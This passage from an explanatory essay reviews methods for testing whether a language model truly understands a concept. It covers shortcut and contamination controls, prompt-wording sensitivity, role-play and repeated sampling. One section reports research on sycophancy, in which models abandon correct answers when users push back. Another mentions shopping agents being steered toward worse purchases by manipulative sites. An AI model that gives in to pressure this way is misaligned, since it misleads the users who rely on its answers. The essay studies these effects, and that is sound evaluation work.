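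- They removed the instructions but kept the record of trees, choices and points.
- They removed everything except the sequence of choices, such as J, J, I.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output J after a symbol that comes before every choice.

They expected a model that understood the task to drop to about chance in the first two versions and to always answer J in the third. Centaur did neither. With missing or misleading instructions, it still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, and better than Llama on two. Given only the sequence of choices, it still beat the specialised models on two of the four. But on every task, it did significantly worse with each altered version than with the original text.

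(News reports may give a different impression. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* says that the misleading instruction was to choose option A, and that Centaur went on choosing the correct answers. In the paper the instruction was to output J, and the score measured how well Centaur predicted people's choices, right or wrong.)

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. Their best evidence is the version with only the choices. People often repeat their last choice or alternate between two, and a model can exploit these habits without knowing what the choices are about. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, also found that Centaur could beat specialised models when it had no task to read. On other tasks, it did worse than those models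 when the history of choices was removed. Beating the specialised models is therefore weak evidence that Centaur understands the task.

The other two versions are less convincing. Even without the instructions, anyone who reads twenty rounds of trees, choices and points can work out what the participant was trying to do, so we shouldn't expect a model that understood the text to drop to chance.

The order to output J has a different problem. Centaur is meant to predict a participant's choices, and the transcript shows that participant repeatedly pressing other keys. A sensible person making the same prediction would conclude that the participant was ignoring the order, and would predict another key. The first choice in each transcript would be a fairer test, because the participant has not yet disobeyed.

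Live Science asked the Centaur team about the criticism but received no reply before publication. The team's most obvious defence is the results in the lower rows of the table, which Liu and Ding don't address. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that the critics had shifted the burden of proof without refuting the wider programme. That seems about right, because the test covered four tasks and Centaur still did best with the original text.

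### Removing one thing at a time

Liu and Ding removed either the instructions or nearly everything. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a more precise experiment on fourteen smaller models that they had trained on Centaur's data. They distinguish two possible shortcuts. A model might need only the history of choices, or it might also use the recurring arrangement of the sentences to find those choices, without using what the sentences mean. To test the second, they replaced details such as "a big black triangle" with generic placeholders and kept the rest of the wording.

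This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and left them below chance, so the choices and layout can't explain most of their success. In another test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of the rounds. The models' predictions hardly changed when the rounds were independent, but they did change when earlier responses determined what came next, as they should.

The 75.7% probably includes some damage from the placeholders themselves. A model that had only lost information could still guess and score at chance. Scoring below chance means giving people's choices less probability than guessing would, perhaps because the models had never seen text like this. The models also had at most 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights), while Centaur has 70 billion, so the result makes a pure shortcut in Centaur less likely but doesn't rule it out.

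All fourteen of Oh and Gobet's models predicted new participants in the old experiments better than the best model without the extra training, but only three did so on eighteen new experiments. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur itself did worse than a specialised model on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. The test requires people to work out a rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur kept following old rules much more often than people do. It succeeds on some new experiments and fails on others, which is consistent with a mixture of general ability and habits that suit the training data.

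### Equal output from different systems

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, give another argument against Centaur. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring that a machine works like a person because its output matches a person's. If a system that clearly doesn't work like a person produces the same output as Centaur, they argue, that output can't show that Centaur works like a person.

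To find such systems, they used a task in which a participant chooses a spaceship, which usually goes to one planet but sometimes to another, and then chooses an alien who may give them treasure. They connected five ordinary language models, not trained on Centaur's data, to a file about the task's rewards. These systems scored between about 0.54 and 0.58 on predicting people's choices, compared with 0.51 for Centaur and 0.61 for a specialised model.

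The logic is sound, and it is the same as for LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the two programs that predict how far an object falls. The experiment supports it less well. Da Pelo and colleagues estimated each probability by asking the model 150 times, while Centaur's came straight from the model, and they warn against treating the scores as strictly comparable. Their file also contained reward information for the round that the model was predicting. When they removed it, the scores of the two models they report worsened to 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 for guessing. Centaur has to predict each choice before it reads the outcome, so most of the match depended on information that Centaur didn't have.

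Their conclusion is also about working *like a person*, which the explanatory claim about M doesn't require. M could grasp how strict dominance works even if it compares Ann's payoffs column by column in a way that no brain does.

### Questions with one fact changed

Testers can expose a shortcut by removing information, or by changing a fact so that the right answer changes and checking whether the model's answer changes too. Changing a fact also tests for *contamination*, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, because a contaminated model may repeat an answer that is no longer correct.

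The best-known dispute over altered questions is about theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think. In a typical test, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". To work out what Sam expects to find inside, one has to set aside what is really in the bag. In early 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that a version of GPT-3.5 solved most problems of this kind. Tomer Ullman soon tested the model on slightly altered versions. In one, the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but the model still answered that she believed it was full of chocolate.

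Kosinski answered with a stricter test, published in 2024. It had 40 tasks, each with eight versions, including some in which the character had no reason to be mistaken. A model solved a task only if it got all eight versions right. Guessing between two answers each time would solve about one task in 256. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks and GPT-3.5 solved 20%. GPT-4 could not have done this by always answering with the label, though it may have used subtler shortcuts.

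In a 2025 review, Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman concluded that a growing number of tests had not brought agreement. They thought this was partly because some researchers want models to behave as people do, while others want them to reach their answers the way people do. Neither group can now conclude much from a model passing the old bag problem. In 2026, researchers such as Saxena and colleagues moved on to studying whether models use what they recognise about a character's beliefs.

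In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school arithmetic problems from a popular test into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Models usually scored lower on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers also added facts that looked relevant but weren't. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones.

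In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) found the same weakness in tests where a model must work out who or what a word such as "he" refers to. Models did well on the standard tests but often failed after slight changes that were unlikely to trouble a person.

But an altered question may also be harder than the original. If the numbers change from 4 and 5 to 37 and 48, a model may fail because it multiplies poorly, even if it never memorised the original problem. To control for this, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote over a thousand new problems in 2024, modelled on the same school test. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers, and checked that people solved the new problems about as often as the old ones. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that memory had inflated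 their original scores, but many of the strongest models hardly dropped at all. Leading models have since gone far beyond school arithmetic, so neither set of figures describes them, but altered questions should still be matched to the originals for difficulty.

### A prisoner's dilemma with different sentences

M's training data almost certainly includes the prisoner's dilemma, the most famous example of strict dominance. The police question two suspects, Ann and Ben, in separate rooms, and each can confess or stay silent. In a common version, they each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. Each wants only to spend as little time in prison as possible. Confessing is strictly dominant for Ann, because she gets zero years instead of one if Ben stays silent, and five instead of ten if he confesses.

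If M says so, it may be comparing sentences or remembering that prisoners in this story should confess. To find out, the examiner can change the story so that a suspect who confesses alone gets two years instead of going free:

| Ann's sentence | Ben stays silent | Ben confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann stays silent** | 1 year | 10 years |
| **Ann confesses** | 2 years | 5 years |

Ann now does better by making the same choice as Ben, so she has no strictly dominant strategy. In a further version, someone who stays silent while the other confesses gets four years instead of ten. Silence is then strictly dominant, because it gets Ann one year instead of two if Ben stays silent, and four instead of five if he confesses.

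These versions separate memory from the shortcut of looking for the best single payoff, which here is the shortest sentence.

| Version | Correct answer | Answer from memory | Answer from the shortest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Confess | Confess | Confess |
| Confessing alone gets two years | Neither | Confess | Stay silent |
| The same, and silence alone gets four years | Stay silent | Confess | Stay silent |

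All three methods give the same answer to the original story, so even a hundred correct answers to it could not show which method M uses. The second version makes a single change to the story, and M's answer to it can show this. The third version is also needed because M may have learned to expect trick versions of famous puzzles and to answer "neither" whenever the story looks altered.

If M gets the second version wrong, it may find the new numbers harder. The control is to put the same numbers into a story that nobody knows. Suppose two farmers each decide whether to harvest early or late, and the numbers are days of lost work. If M answers many differently worded versions of each, the results might look like this:

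| Story | Original numbers | Numbers from the second version | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners | 98% | 40% | 58 points |
| Farmers | 95% | 93% | 2 points |

M lost only 2 points with the new numbers in the farmers' story, so the numbers probably explain only about 2 of the 58 points it lost in the prisoners' story. The other 56 points must be related to the prisoners' story itself, and if M's wrong answers are nearly all "confess", memory is the obvious explanation. M could apparently still apply the concept in the farmers' story, where it had no famous answer to recall.

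If M had also dropped to 45% on the farmers, remembering the prisoner's dilemma would not explain the result. The broad claim would still be unsupported, because M would still be failing ordinary cases of strict dominance. The examiner should then give both stories to students who know the definition, to see whether they also find the new numbers hard.

### The controls in order

The controls below start with the cheapest. The first is unusual because M should fail it.

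| Control | What M should do | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hide the payoffs but keep the wording and answer options. | Do no better than guessing | Clues in the wording or in the pattern of correct answers |
| 2. Replace published questions with new ones. | Keep succeeding | Memory of particular questions |
| 3. Change the payoffs in a famous story so that the answer changes. | Change its answer to match | Memory of the usual answer |
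| 4. Use tables on which known shortcuts give wrong answers. | Keep succeeding | Those shortcuts |
| 5. Add a suspected cue that points to the wrong answer. | Ignore the cue | Reliance on that cue |
| 6. If M fails an altered question, put the same payoffs into an unfamiliar story and test people too. | Fail again if the payoffs are the problem | Blaming memory when the question was just harder |

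For the first control, guessing doesn't always score one in three. If "neither" is correct for 60% of the questions, a model that always says "neither" will score 60%. For the fifth, if the examiner has usually listed the strictly dominant option first, listing it last shows whether M has been relying on the option's position, much as Pfungst's deliberate movements showed which cues Hans was using.

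New questions help rule out memory, but they don't rule out shortcuts. If the payoffs are whole numbers from 1 to 100, there are 100⁴, or 100 million, ways to fill in Ann's side of a two-by-two table, and M can't have memorised more than a small fraction of them. But a shortcut such as looking for the largest payoff works just as well on new tables as on old ones, so the fourth control is necessary even if the examiner is certain the questions are new.

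Most companies don't publish their training data, so an examiner usually can't check whether it included a particular question. If a web search finds the question with its answer, M may well have been trained on it, but a failed search doesn't rule that out, because the training data could include the question from a private collection or in another wording. It is safer to assume that M was trained on everything published before its training ended, and to write new questions or have a program generate the payoffs. The examiner should keep these questions private. Even asking M may reveal them to the company that runs it, so a later model will need a new set.

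The examiner can also ask the company to search its training data for the test questions and report what it finds. If the company refuses, a high score on published questions is still evidence that the model can answer those questions, but any claim that it understands the concept has to be based on its answers to new ones.

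## When the answer changes with the prompt

An examiner who has ruled out memory and shortcuts may still get conflicting answers from M. It may find Ann's strictly dominant strategy one day and miss it the next, or get a table right and then go wrong when the same payoffs come in sentences. Such inconsistency would make us doubt a student's grasp of the concept, but with a language model we should ask what changed. M may have drawn a different answer at random. The prompt may have changed in format, in wording or in the role it gave M, or the user may have argued with M. These causes have different implications for whether M understands the concept, and several of them change at once in ordinary conversation, so the examiner has to vary them one at a time.

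### Asking the same thing again

Random variation is the easiest to measure. The examiner sends the same prompt many times, each in a fresh conversation, and counts how often each answer appears.

Suppose two models, Steady and Chancy, both score 80% on 50 questions about dominance. Steady gets the same 40 questions right every time, while Chancy has an 80% chance of getting each question right on each attempt. You can't tell them apart from a single run. But if each model answers every question five times, Steady will get 40 questions right all five times and Chancy only about 16, because 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

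Steady probably has a specific misunderstanding, and the examiner can look for something its ten wrong answers have in common, such as ties. Chancy has no such misunderstanding, but no one can rely on it to answer any given question correctly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore counts a task as within a model's stable capability only if the model's chance of success is above a set threshold, which excludes lucky guesses.

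If each question has two possible answers and Chancy's errors are independent, the majority of its five answers will be right 94% of the time. Polling improves accuracy, but the 94% describes Chancy together with the polling procedure, so a claim about Chancy alone should use the 80% figure.

Recent models still vary from run to run. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, scores each model on accuracy and, more strictly, on consistency over repeated runs. The consistency scores were 10.3 percentage points lower on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more accurate than GPT-5.4 (74.3% against 70.7%) but less consistent (58.0% against 63.0%). Someone who ran the test once would have preferred Haiku, although more of its right answers were due to luck.

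Testers often avoid variation between repeated answers by making the model always choose its most probable token. The answers then nearly always agree, but testers can't tell a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 from one that gives it 0.99.

### Format and wording

Early research on prompt wording found that models were too insensitive to it. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, had models decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts asked that question directly. Others put an irrelevant remark between the sentences, about how long to boil fish flakes for stock, or asked a misleading question, such as whether the text was sports news. When given a few worked examples, the models learned the task just as quickly with the irrelevant remark as with the proper instructions. Some misleading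 prompts worked nearly as well too. This was true even of GPT-3, the largest model in the study. The models seemed to be learning the task from something other than the meaning of the instructions.

In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave people similar prompts without the worked examples. Like the models, people ignored irrelevant remarks and guessed the intended task. When the prompt included an irrelevant remark about Middle English, people scored 79% on the intended task and GPT-4 scored 75%. When the question was misleading, people answered it as written, whereas most of the models carried on with the original task. GPT-4 behaved more like the people. So carrying on with the original task despite a misleading question was a sign that a model had failed to understand, but doing so despite an irrelevant remark was not.

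Other researchers found the opposite fault, in which models reacted to changes that should not have mattered. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only such things as spacing, punctuation and capital letters in the labels. For each task they calculated the *spread*, which is the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst:

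spread = maxᵢ a(pᵢ) − minᵢ a(pᵢ)

Here a(pᵢ) is the model's accuracy with format pᵢ. With ten formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 points, but the spread for LLaMA-2-13B reached 76 points on one task. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models. In one task, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's score by an average of 28 points and raised the score of a larger model from the same family by 46. On a rhyming task, two models tied for first place with 74% when each was given its best wording, but averaged only 17% and 15% over all the wordings. Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that testers learn very little from a score on a single prompt, and should use many prompts and summarise the results to suit their purpose.

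Much of this sensitivity may have come from how the answers were marked. Many tests use a program that looks for an exact string and might accept "(B)" but reject "The answer is Bottom". Others compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, without having it write a reply. If rewording the prompt makes the model more likely to start with "The", its score can fall even if its full reply would have been right.

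Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this explanation on seven models and six sets of questions, with 12 wordings of the instructions. They marked the answers first by the usual rigid methods and then with another language model, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the official one. On one set of school science questions, the accuracy of the model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid marking, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when the language model marked the answers. On mathematics problems, a program that could recognise equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the language model's, which suggests that the problem was rigid marking, not automatic marking in general. Similarly, *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that gaps between a model's scores in different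 languages shrink when the marking allows for paraphrases of the answer options.

Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities of options, and Mizrahi and colleagues partly relied on exact matching, so the criticism applies to both. But it doesn't explain everything. Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of the answers. The answers to the 12 wordings were all right or all wrong for only 73% of the questions, and for only 52% on a set of difficult science questions. The models always output their most probable token, so random sampling can't explain why the answers varied.

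A stable average can hide these changes. If M gets questions 1 to 40 of a 50-question test right with one wording and questions 11 to 50 right with another, it scores 80% both times, but the wording has changed the result on 20 questions. This may not matter to somebody choosing a model for a job, but it should matter to somebody who claims that M understands the concept, because the change in wording had nothing to do with the concept.

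### Newer models

More recent results depend on what the researchers changed. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers kept the questions the same and changed only what surrounded them. The models answered with no special prompt, with an instruction to act as an expert, and with a fixed answer format. No model's score differed significantly between these conditions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 scored close to the maximum, which left little room for a difference, but the eight also included small models.

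*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed the questions too. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, missing small words, odd spacing | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Extra characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 |
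| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |

These figures probably overstate the effect of the changes. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so some of the variation may be random, and picking the worst of several noisy scores will show a drop even if the changes have no effect. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, though reasoning may not help much. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss from changes to the wording fell only from 2.79 points to 2.38.

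Two smaller results concern models released in 2026. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on two wordings of each of ten moral problems. Each model gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine problems, whether or not it reasoned first. With so few problems, the true rates could easily be 20 points lower. *AlienBench* (2026) scores how novel a model's output is on a task with no right answers. Claude Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 across six wordings of the same request.

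Wording seems to matter less for strong models when the question is clear and has a definite answer. Questions about strict dominance fit that description, so if M is a current model, a score that depends heavily on the wording needs explaining. But the problem may not have gone away. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) compared methods of training models specifically to withstand rewording, and the gap between the best and worst prompts was still as high as 40–57% of performance.

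An examiner measuring sensitivity to wording should write the wordings before seeing any answers and have someone else confirm that they mean the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends keeping the content, answer format, reasoning level and marking constant across wordings, so a change of format needs its own comparison. The examiner should also measure random variation separately. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) put each question to a model ten times with one prompt, and then with 30 variants of the prompt while keeping randomness to a minimum. The test should also include some versions that change the meaning, because Webson and Pavlick's models would have looked stable to anyone who only checked that their answers stayed the same.

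### Ten wordings of fifty questions

Suppose the examiner writes 50 questions about dominant strategies, puts each in ten wordings, and asks M every version five times. That makes 2,500 answers, 250 for each wording. M's accuracy on the ten wordings, rounded to the nearest percent, is 96, 95, 95, 94, 94, 93, 92, 91, 80 and 60%. The mean is 89%, and the spread between the best and worst wordings is 36 points. The wording that scored 60% gives the payoffs in sentences instead of a table.

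| Figure | Claim it supports | What could undermine that claim |
|---|---|---|
| Best: 96% | With this wording, M gets about 96% of such questions right. | The examiner chose the wording after seeing the scores. |
| Mean: 89% | A person who picks one of the ten wordings at random has an 89% chance of a right answer. | People don't use the ten wordings equally often. |
| Worst: 60% | With any of these ten wordings, M gets at least about 60% right. | An eleventh wording might be worse. |

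The 96% supports a narrow claim, and it is the figure that matters to a developer who can put the same wording around every question. It also slightly overstates how well the model does with that wording. The wordings that scored 96%, 95% and 94% may be equally good, and the top one may have come first by luck. For this reason, Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the best prompt on new questions.

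The mean covers only the examiner's ten wordings, which aren't a random sample of the ways people ask. If half of M's users wrote their payoffs in sentences and the other half used the other nine wordings equally, M would be right only about 76% of the time. Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score, the best accuracy multiplied by one minus the gap between best and mean. For M this gives 0.96 × (1 − 0.07) ≈ 0.89, which, like the mean, doesn't show how M does on its worst wording.

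The 60% matters most for the broad claim, which covers new cases in any wording people ordinarily use. Putting payoffs in sentences is ordinary, so the examiner can't say that M applies the concept correctly in ordinary language. If the worst wording had been a string of unlabelled numbers that nobody would type, the same 60% would have been only weak evidence against the claim.

None of these figures shows how many questions M gets right whatever the wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measures this by counting a question as correct only if the model is right on all its paraphrases. The examiner could likewise count the questions M got right all 50 times. There can't be more than 30, because M gave only 150 right answers in the worst wording, and each such question accounts for five of them. There might be none, if M got every question wrong at least once. The ten percentages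 fit both extremes, so a report should include the count.

The examiner wrote only 50 questions, so the 2,500 answers aren't independent. If M gets a question wrong because it misunderstands ties, asking it another 49 times mostly produces the same mistake, and tells us almost nothing about questions that the examiner didn't write. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the 89% would be √(0.89 × 0.11 / 2,500) ≈ 0.6 percentage points. Because they aren't, we can't be confident that M's true accuracy on such questions is within two standard errors, or about 1.2 points, of 89%.

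*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the two kinds of variation. For one wording, with N questions and K repeats of each, the variance of the average score is

(V_questions + V_draws / K) / N

V_questions is how much the model's chance of success varies from question to question, and V_draws is how much its answers to the same question vary. Repeating the questions reduces only the second term. For Steady, V_questions is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and V_draws is 0, so with 50 questions the standard error is 5.7 points however many times we ask each one. For Chancy, V_questions is 0 and V_draws is 0.16, so asking each question five times reduces the standard error from 5.7 points to 2.5.

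If M is like Steady and gets the same questions wrong in every wording, its 2,500 answers give only as much information as 50 independent ones. The standard error of the 89% is then √(0.89 × 0.11 / 50) ≈ 4.4 points, about seven times the naive figure. M can't be exactly like Steady, because its accuracy depends on the wording, so the standard error lies between the two figures. The choice of wordings adds further uncertainty. There are only ten, and M's accuracy across them has a standard deviation of about 11 points, so another ten might well have given a mean several points higher or lower.

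Five repeats are also too few to compare wordings reliably on a single question. If M gets three out of five right in one wording and five out of five in another, the difference may be due to chance. As a rough rule, *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) suggests collecting 20 to 30 answers for most combinations of question and wording before using simple methods to separate the effect of wording from chance. The examiner can still be sure that the worst wording is worse overall, because M gave 250 answers in it. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to write more questions than to repeat the same ones.

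### Which speaker is answering

A prompt can also ask M to play a character. If the examiner asks it to answer as a student who thinks that "dominant" means having the biggest number, M may say that Ben's strictly dominant strategy is Right. This is wrong about the game, but it is what the student would say, so it doesn't show that M misunderstands dominance.

Murray Shanahan and two colleagues argued in 2023 that we should think of everything a chatbot says as role-play. The network can continue text in the voice of almost any character, and the helpful assistant that users normally meet is one of them. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot may say it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If we regenerate its last reply, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A person who did that would be cheating, but on their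 view the chatbot is playing someone who has an object in mind, and several such characters are still possible.

On this view, "Does M understand strict dominance?" could be about the network or about the character it is playing, so the examiner has to say which when specifying the system. A wrong answer M gives while playing the muddled student is no evidence that the network lacks the concept. If M keeps making exactly the student's mistake on new tables, and can correct the student's work when asked to mark it, that is evidence that the network has the concept, because it has to track both the right answer and the wrong one. Right answers depend less on the role, because telling M to be a professor of game theory won't supply a concept it lacks.

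Role-play can't excuse every mistake, though. If the examiner asked M an ordinary question and it answered wrongly, the mistake still counts even if M was playing an assistant who doesn't know game theory, because that assistant is the one people will consult.

To measure the effect of a role, the examiner should keep the wording of the question fixed and change only the description of the speaker. M should give the same answer about Ann as a baker, a judge or a schoolteacher, but a different one as the muddled student. If M does worse as the baker than as the judge, something irrelevant is affecting its answers. These effects can be small. Acting as an expert made no detectable difference on the law school questions, and in Romanou and colleagues' results the most harmful added persona, emotional phrase or explanation lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by less than two points.

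### When the user pushes back

M says that Bottom is Ann's strictly dominant strategy. The user replies, "Are you sure? I think it's Top." M apologises and agrees that it is Top. Researchers call this tendency to go along with the user *sycophancy*, and it is common. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) measured it in a small Qwen model and a small Llama model, pushing back on their answers with doubt, appeals to authority, emotional appeals and social pressure. When the models had answered correctly, they switched to a wrong answer 41.8% and 43.1% of the time. When they had answered wrongly, they switched to the correct answer only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time.

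At the first model's rates, a model that starts with 80 right answers out of 100 would abandon about 33 of them under pushback and correct two or three wrong ones, leaving it with fewer than 50 right. *Not One Belief* (2026) likewise reports that challenges without new information lead models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. If these models had been rechecking their work, we would expect the challenges to help more than they harmed.

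Larger models are less uniform. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, using a control that many studies lack. In one version of a conversation, the user pushes back and asks for the answer again. In the other, the user only asks again. The effect of the pushback is the difference in how often the model changes its answer. If M changes its answer in 30 conversations out of 100 after pushback and in 5 out of 100 without it, the pushback accounts for 25 percentage points and M's own variability for the other 5.

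Most of the results concern 240 short moral stories, where a change of verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 points when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but by only 4.7 when the user mildly disputed its answer without offering another. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13.1 points in the first case and 21.7 in the second. Which of the two models appears more stable therefore depends on the kind of pushback tested.

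When the user stated an opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 5's answers moved far more where the model had already been undecided. The average shift was 25.5 points, but it was 91.7 points on the ten stories where the model's repeated answers were most divided. Where it had given the same verdict 21 times out of 21, the shift was still 17.5 points. So pushback partly reveals uncertainty that repeated sampling would have found anyway, but it also moves answers that were consistent under repeated sampling. Claude Opus 5's answers didn't move, even on the stories where its repeated answers were divided.

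Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, which have right answers. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected its mistake, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. Counting changed answers would not distinguish between these two behaviours.

M may give in even if it has the concept, because part of a chatbot's training rewards replies that people prefer, and people tend to prefer agreement. The examiner can test for this by asking M to justify its new answer from the payoffs. If M invents a comparison that the table contradicts and doesn't correct it, its grasp of the concept is in doubt. If it compares the payoffs correctly and returns to Bottom, it had probably only been agreeing. The difference may not matter much to someone who wants to rely on M, because anyone who wrongly suspects that the answer is Top will end up with Top.

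### Whether an ability can come and go

M identifies strictly dominant strategies 96% of the time with one wording of the prompt and 60% with another. One could say that M has the ability but sometimes fails to use it, or that an ability which depends on the wording isn't the ability in question. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if the model's average performance is well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. M's average is high enough to meet this definition, but its robustness is doubtful, so the definition doesn't settle whether M has the ability. The paper also calls a capability *latent* if prompting or directly adjusting the model's internal workings can bring it out, and *absent* if the model needs further training to gain it.

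The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose a *conditional analysis*. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. A failure therefore doesn't show that a model lacks an ability if the model wasn't trying to use it. If M took the question written in sentences to be about which option is the best bet overall, it wasn't trying to find a strictly dominant strategy, and its wrong answers don't show that it can't find one.

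It is hard to say when a language model is trying. Harding and Sharadin offer a version of their analysis that researchers can apply to such models, but in any version the sign of trying must be independent of success. Otherwise every failure would count as a failure to try, and no model would lack any ability. For M, a reasonable sign of trying would be a reply that compares Ann's payoffs under each of Ben's choices. If M makes those comparisons and still gets 40% of the answers wrong, it has tried and failed.

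Conditional analyses of human abilities hold that a person can do something if they would succeed if they tried. Keith Lehrer's old objection imagines a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would pick one up if he tried, but he can't bring himself to try, so it seems wrong to say he can. The same problem could arise for a model trained to refuse every question about prisoners. It might answer correctly if it tried, but if no prompt could ever get it to try, this would be hard to check and of no use to anyone.

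Something can also *mask* a disposition. A glass packed in foam won't break when it falls, but it is still fragile. Similarly, telling M to reply in one word may mask its ability by leaving it no room to compare payoffs. *CAVEAT* (2026) may contain a real example. It tests models that shop online on sites designed to steer them towards worse purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best purchase 51.7% of the time with little reasoning and 90.0% with more. The models did better on the same decisions without the steering, so evidently they could tell which purchase was best, but the steering stopped them from acting on it.

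To show that a prompt is masking an ability, the examiner has to remove the interference without hinting at the concept. The share of wordings that work also matters. M scores above 90% with eight wordings out of ten, so it makes sense to treat the other two as exceptions and look for what went wrong. If M had scored 60% with nine wordings and 96% with one, it would be more accurate to say that it can handle one way of asking.

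Philosophers also distinguish a general ability from a specific one. A pianist with no piano nearby has the general ability to play but lacks the specific ability to play now. Similarly, M may have the general ability to identify strictly dominant strategies but lack the specific ability to do so when the payoffs are written in sentences. A user who describes payoffs in sentences needs M to have that specific ability.

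People's answers also depend on the wording of a question, so it would be unfair to demand that M's never do. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that was expected to kill 600 people, and asked participants to choose between two programmes. Of those told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. Of those told instead that 400 people would die for certain under that programme, only 22% chose it. We wouldn't conclude from this that the participants didn't understand subtraction. Models don't always share these weaknesses, though. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports that models resisted emotional stories when they had explicit rules to apply, and contrasts this with their susceptibility in more open-ended judgements.

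Framing effects mostly concern which option people prefer, but a question about strict dominance has a correct answer that doesn't depend on preference. The wording would therefore probably affect people who know the definition much less than it affected people's choices in the disease problem. The examiner can test this by giving each of the ten wordings to a different group of people who know the definition, so that nobody sees the same question twice. If their accuracy also falls to around 60% when the payoffs are given in sentences, the wording is hard for people too, and M's result is no special reason to doubt that it understands strict dominance. If their accuracy stays above 90%, M has a weakness that people who understand the concept don't share, and the claim that M understands it should be limited to payoffs given in tables.

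## Deciding what a failure shows

M may get a question about strict dominance wrong for reasons unrelated to strict dominance. It might have mistaken Ben's payoffs for Ann's, or subtracted a cost wrongly in the story of the baker. A wrong answer is therefore evidence against understanding that further evidence could overturn, and the same is true of a right answer as evidence for it. The examiner has to allow for such causes without excusing every mistake.

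### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what a speaker knows about their language, from *performance*, what they do with that knowledge on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". She knows the past tense of "swim" and has merely misspoken. She may also lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses because of her limited memory, not her grammar. But if she can't follow a sentence in Mandarin, it is because she doesn't know the language.

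Psychologists use the distinction to interpret the failures of infants and animals. Babies may drop their favourite toys only because they can't control their hands, not because they don't understand gravity. When infants watched a puppet show, which requires no hand control, they stared longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised. Chimpanzees, similarly, might fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people who taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone thinks this failure makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

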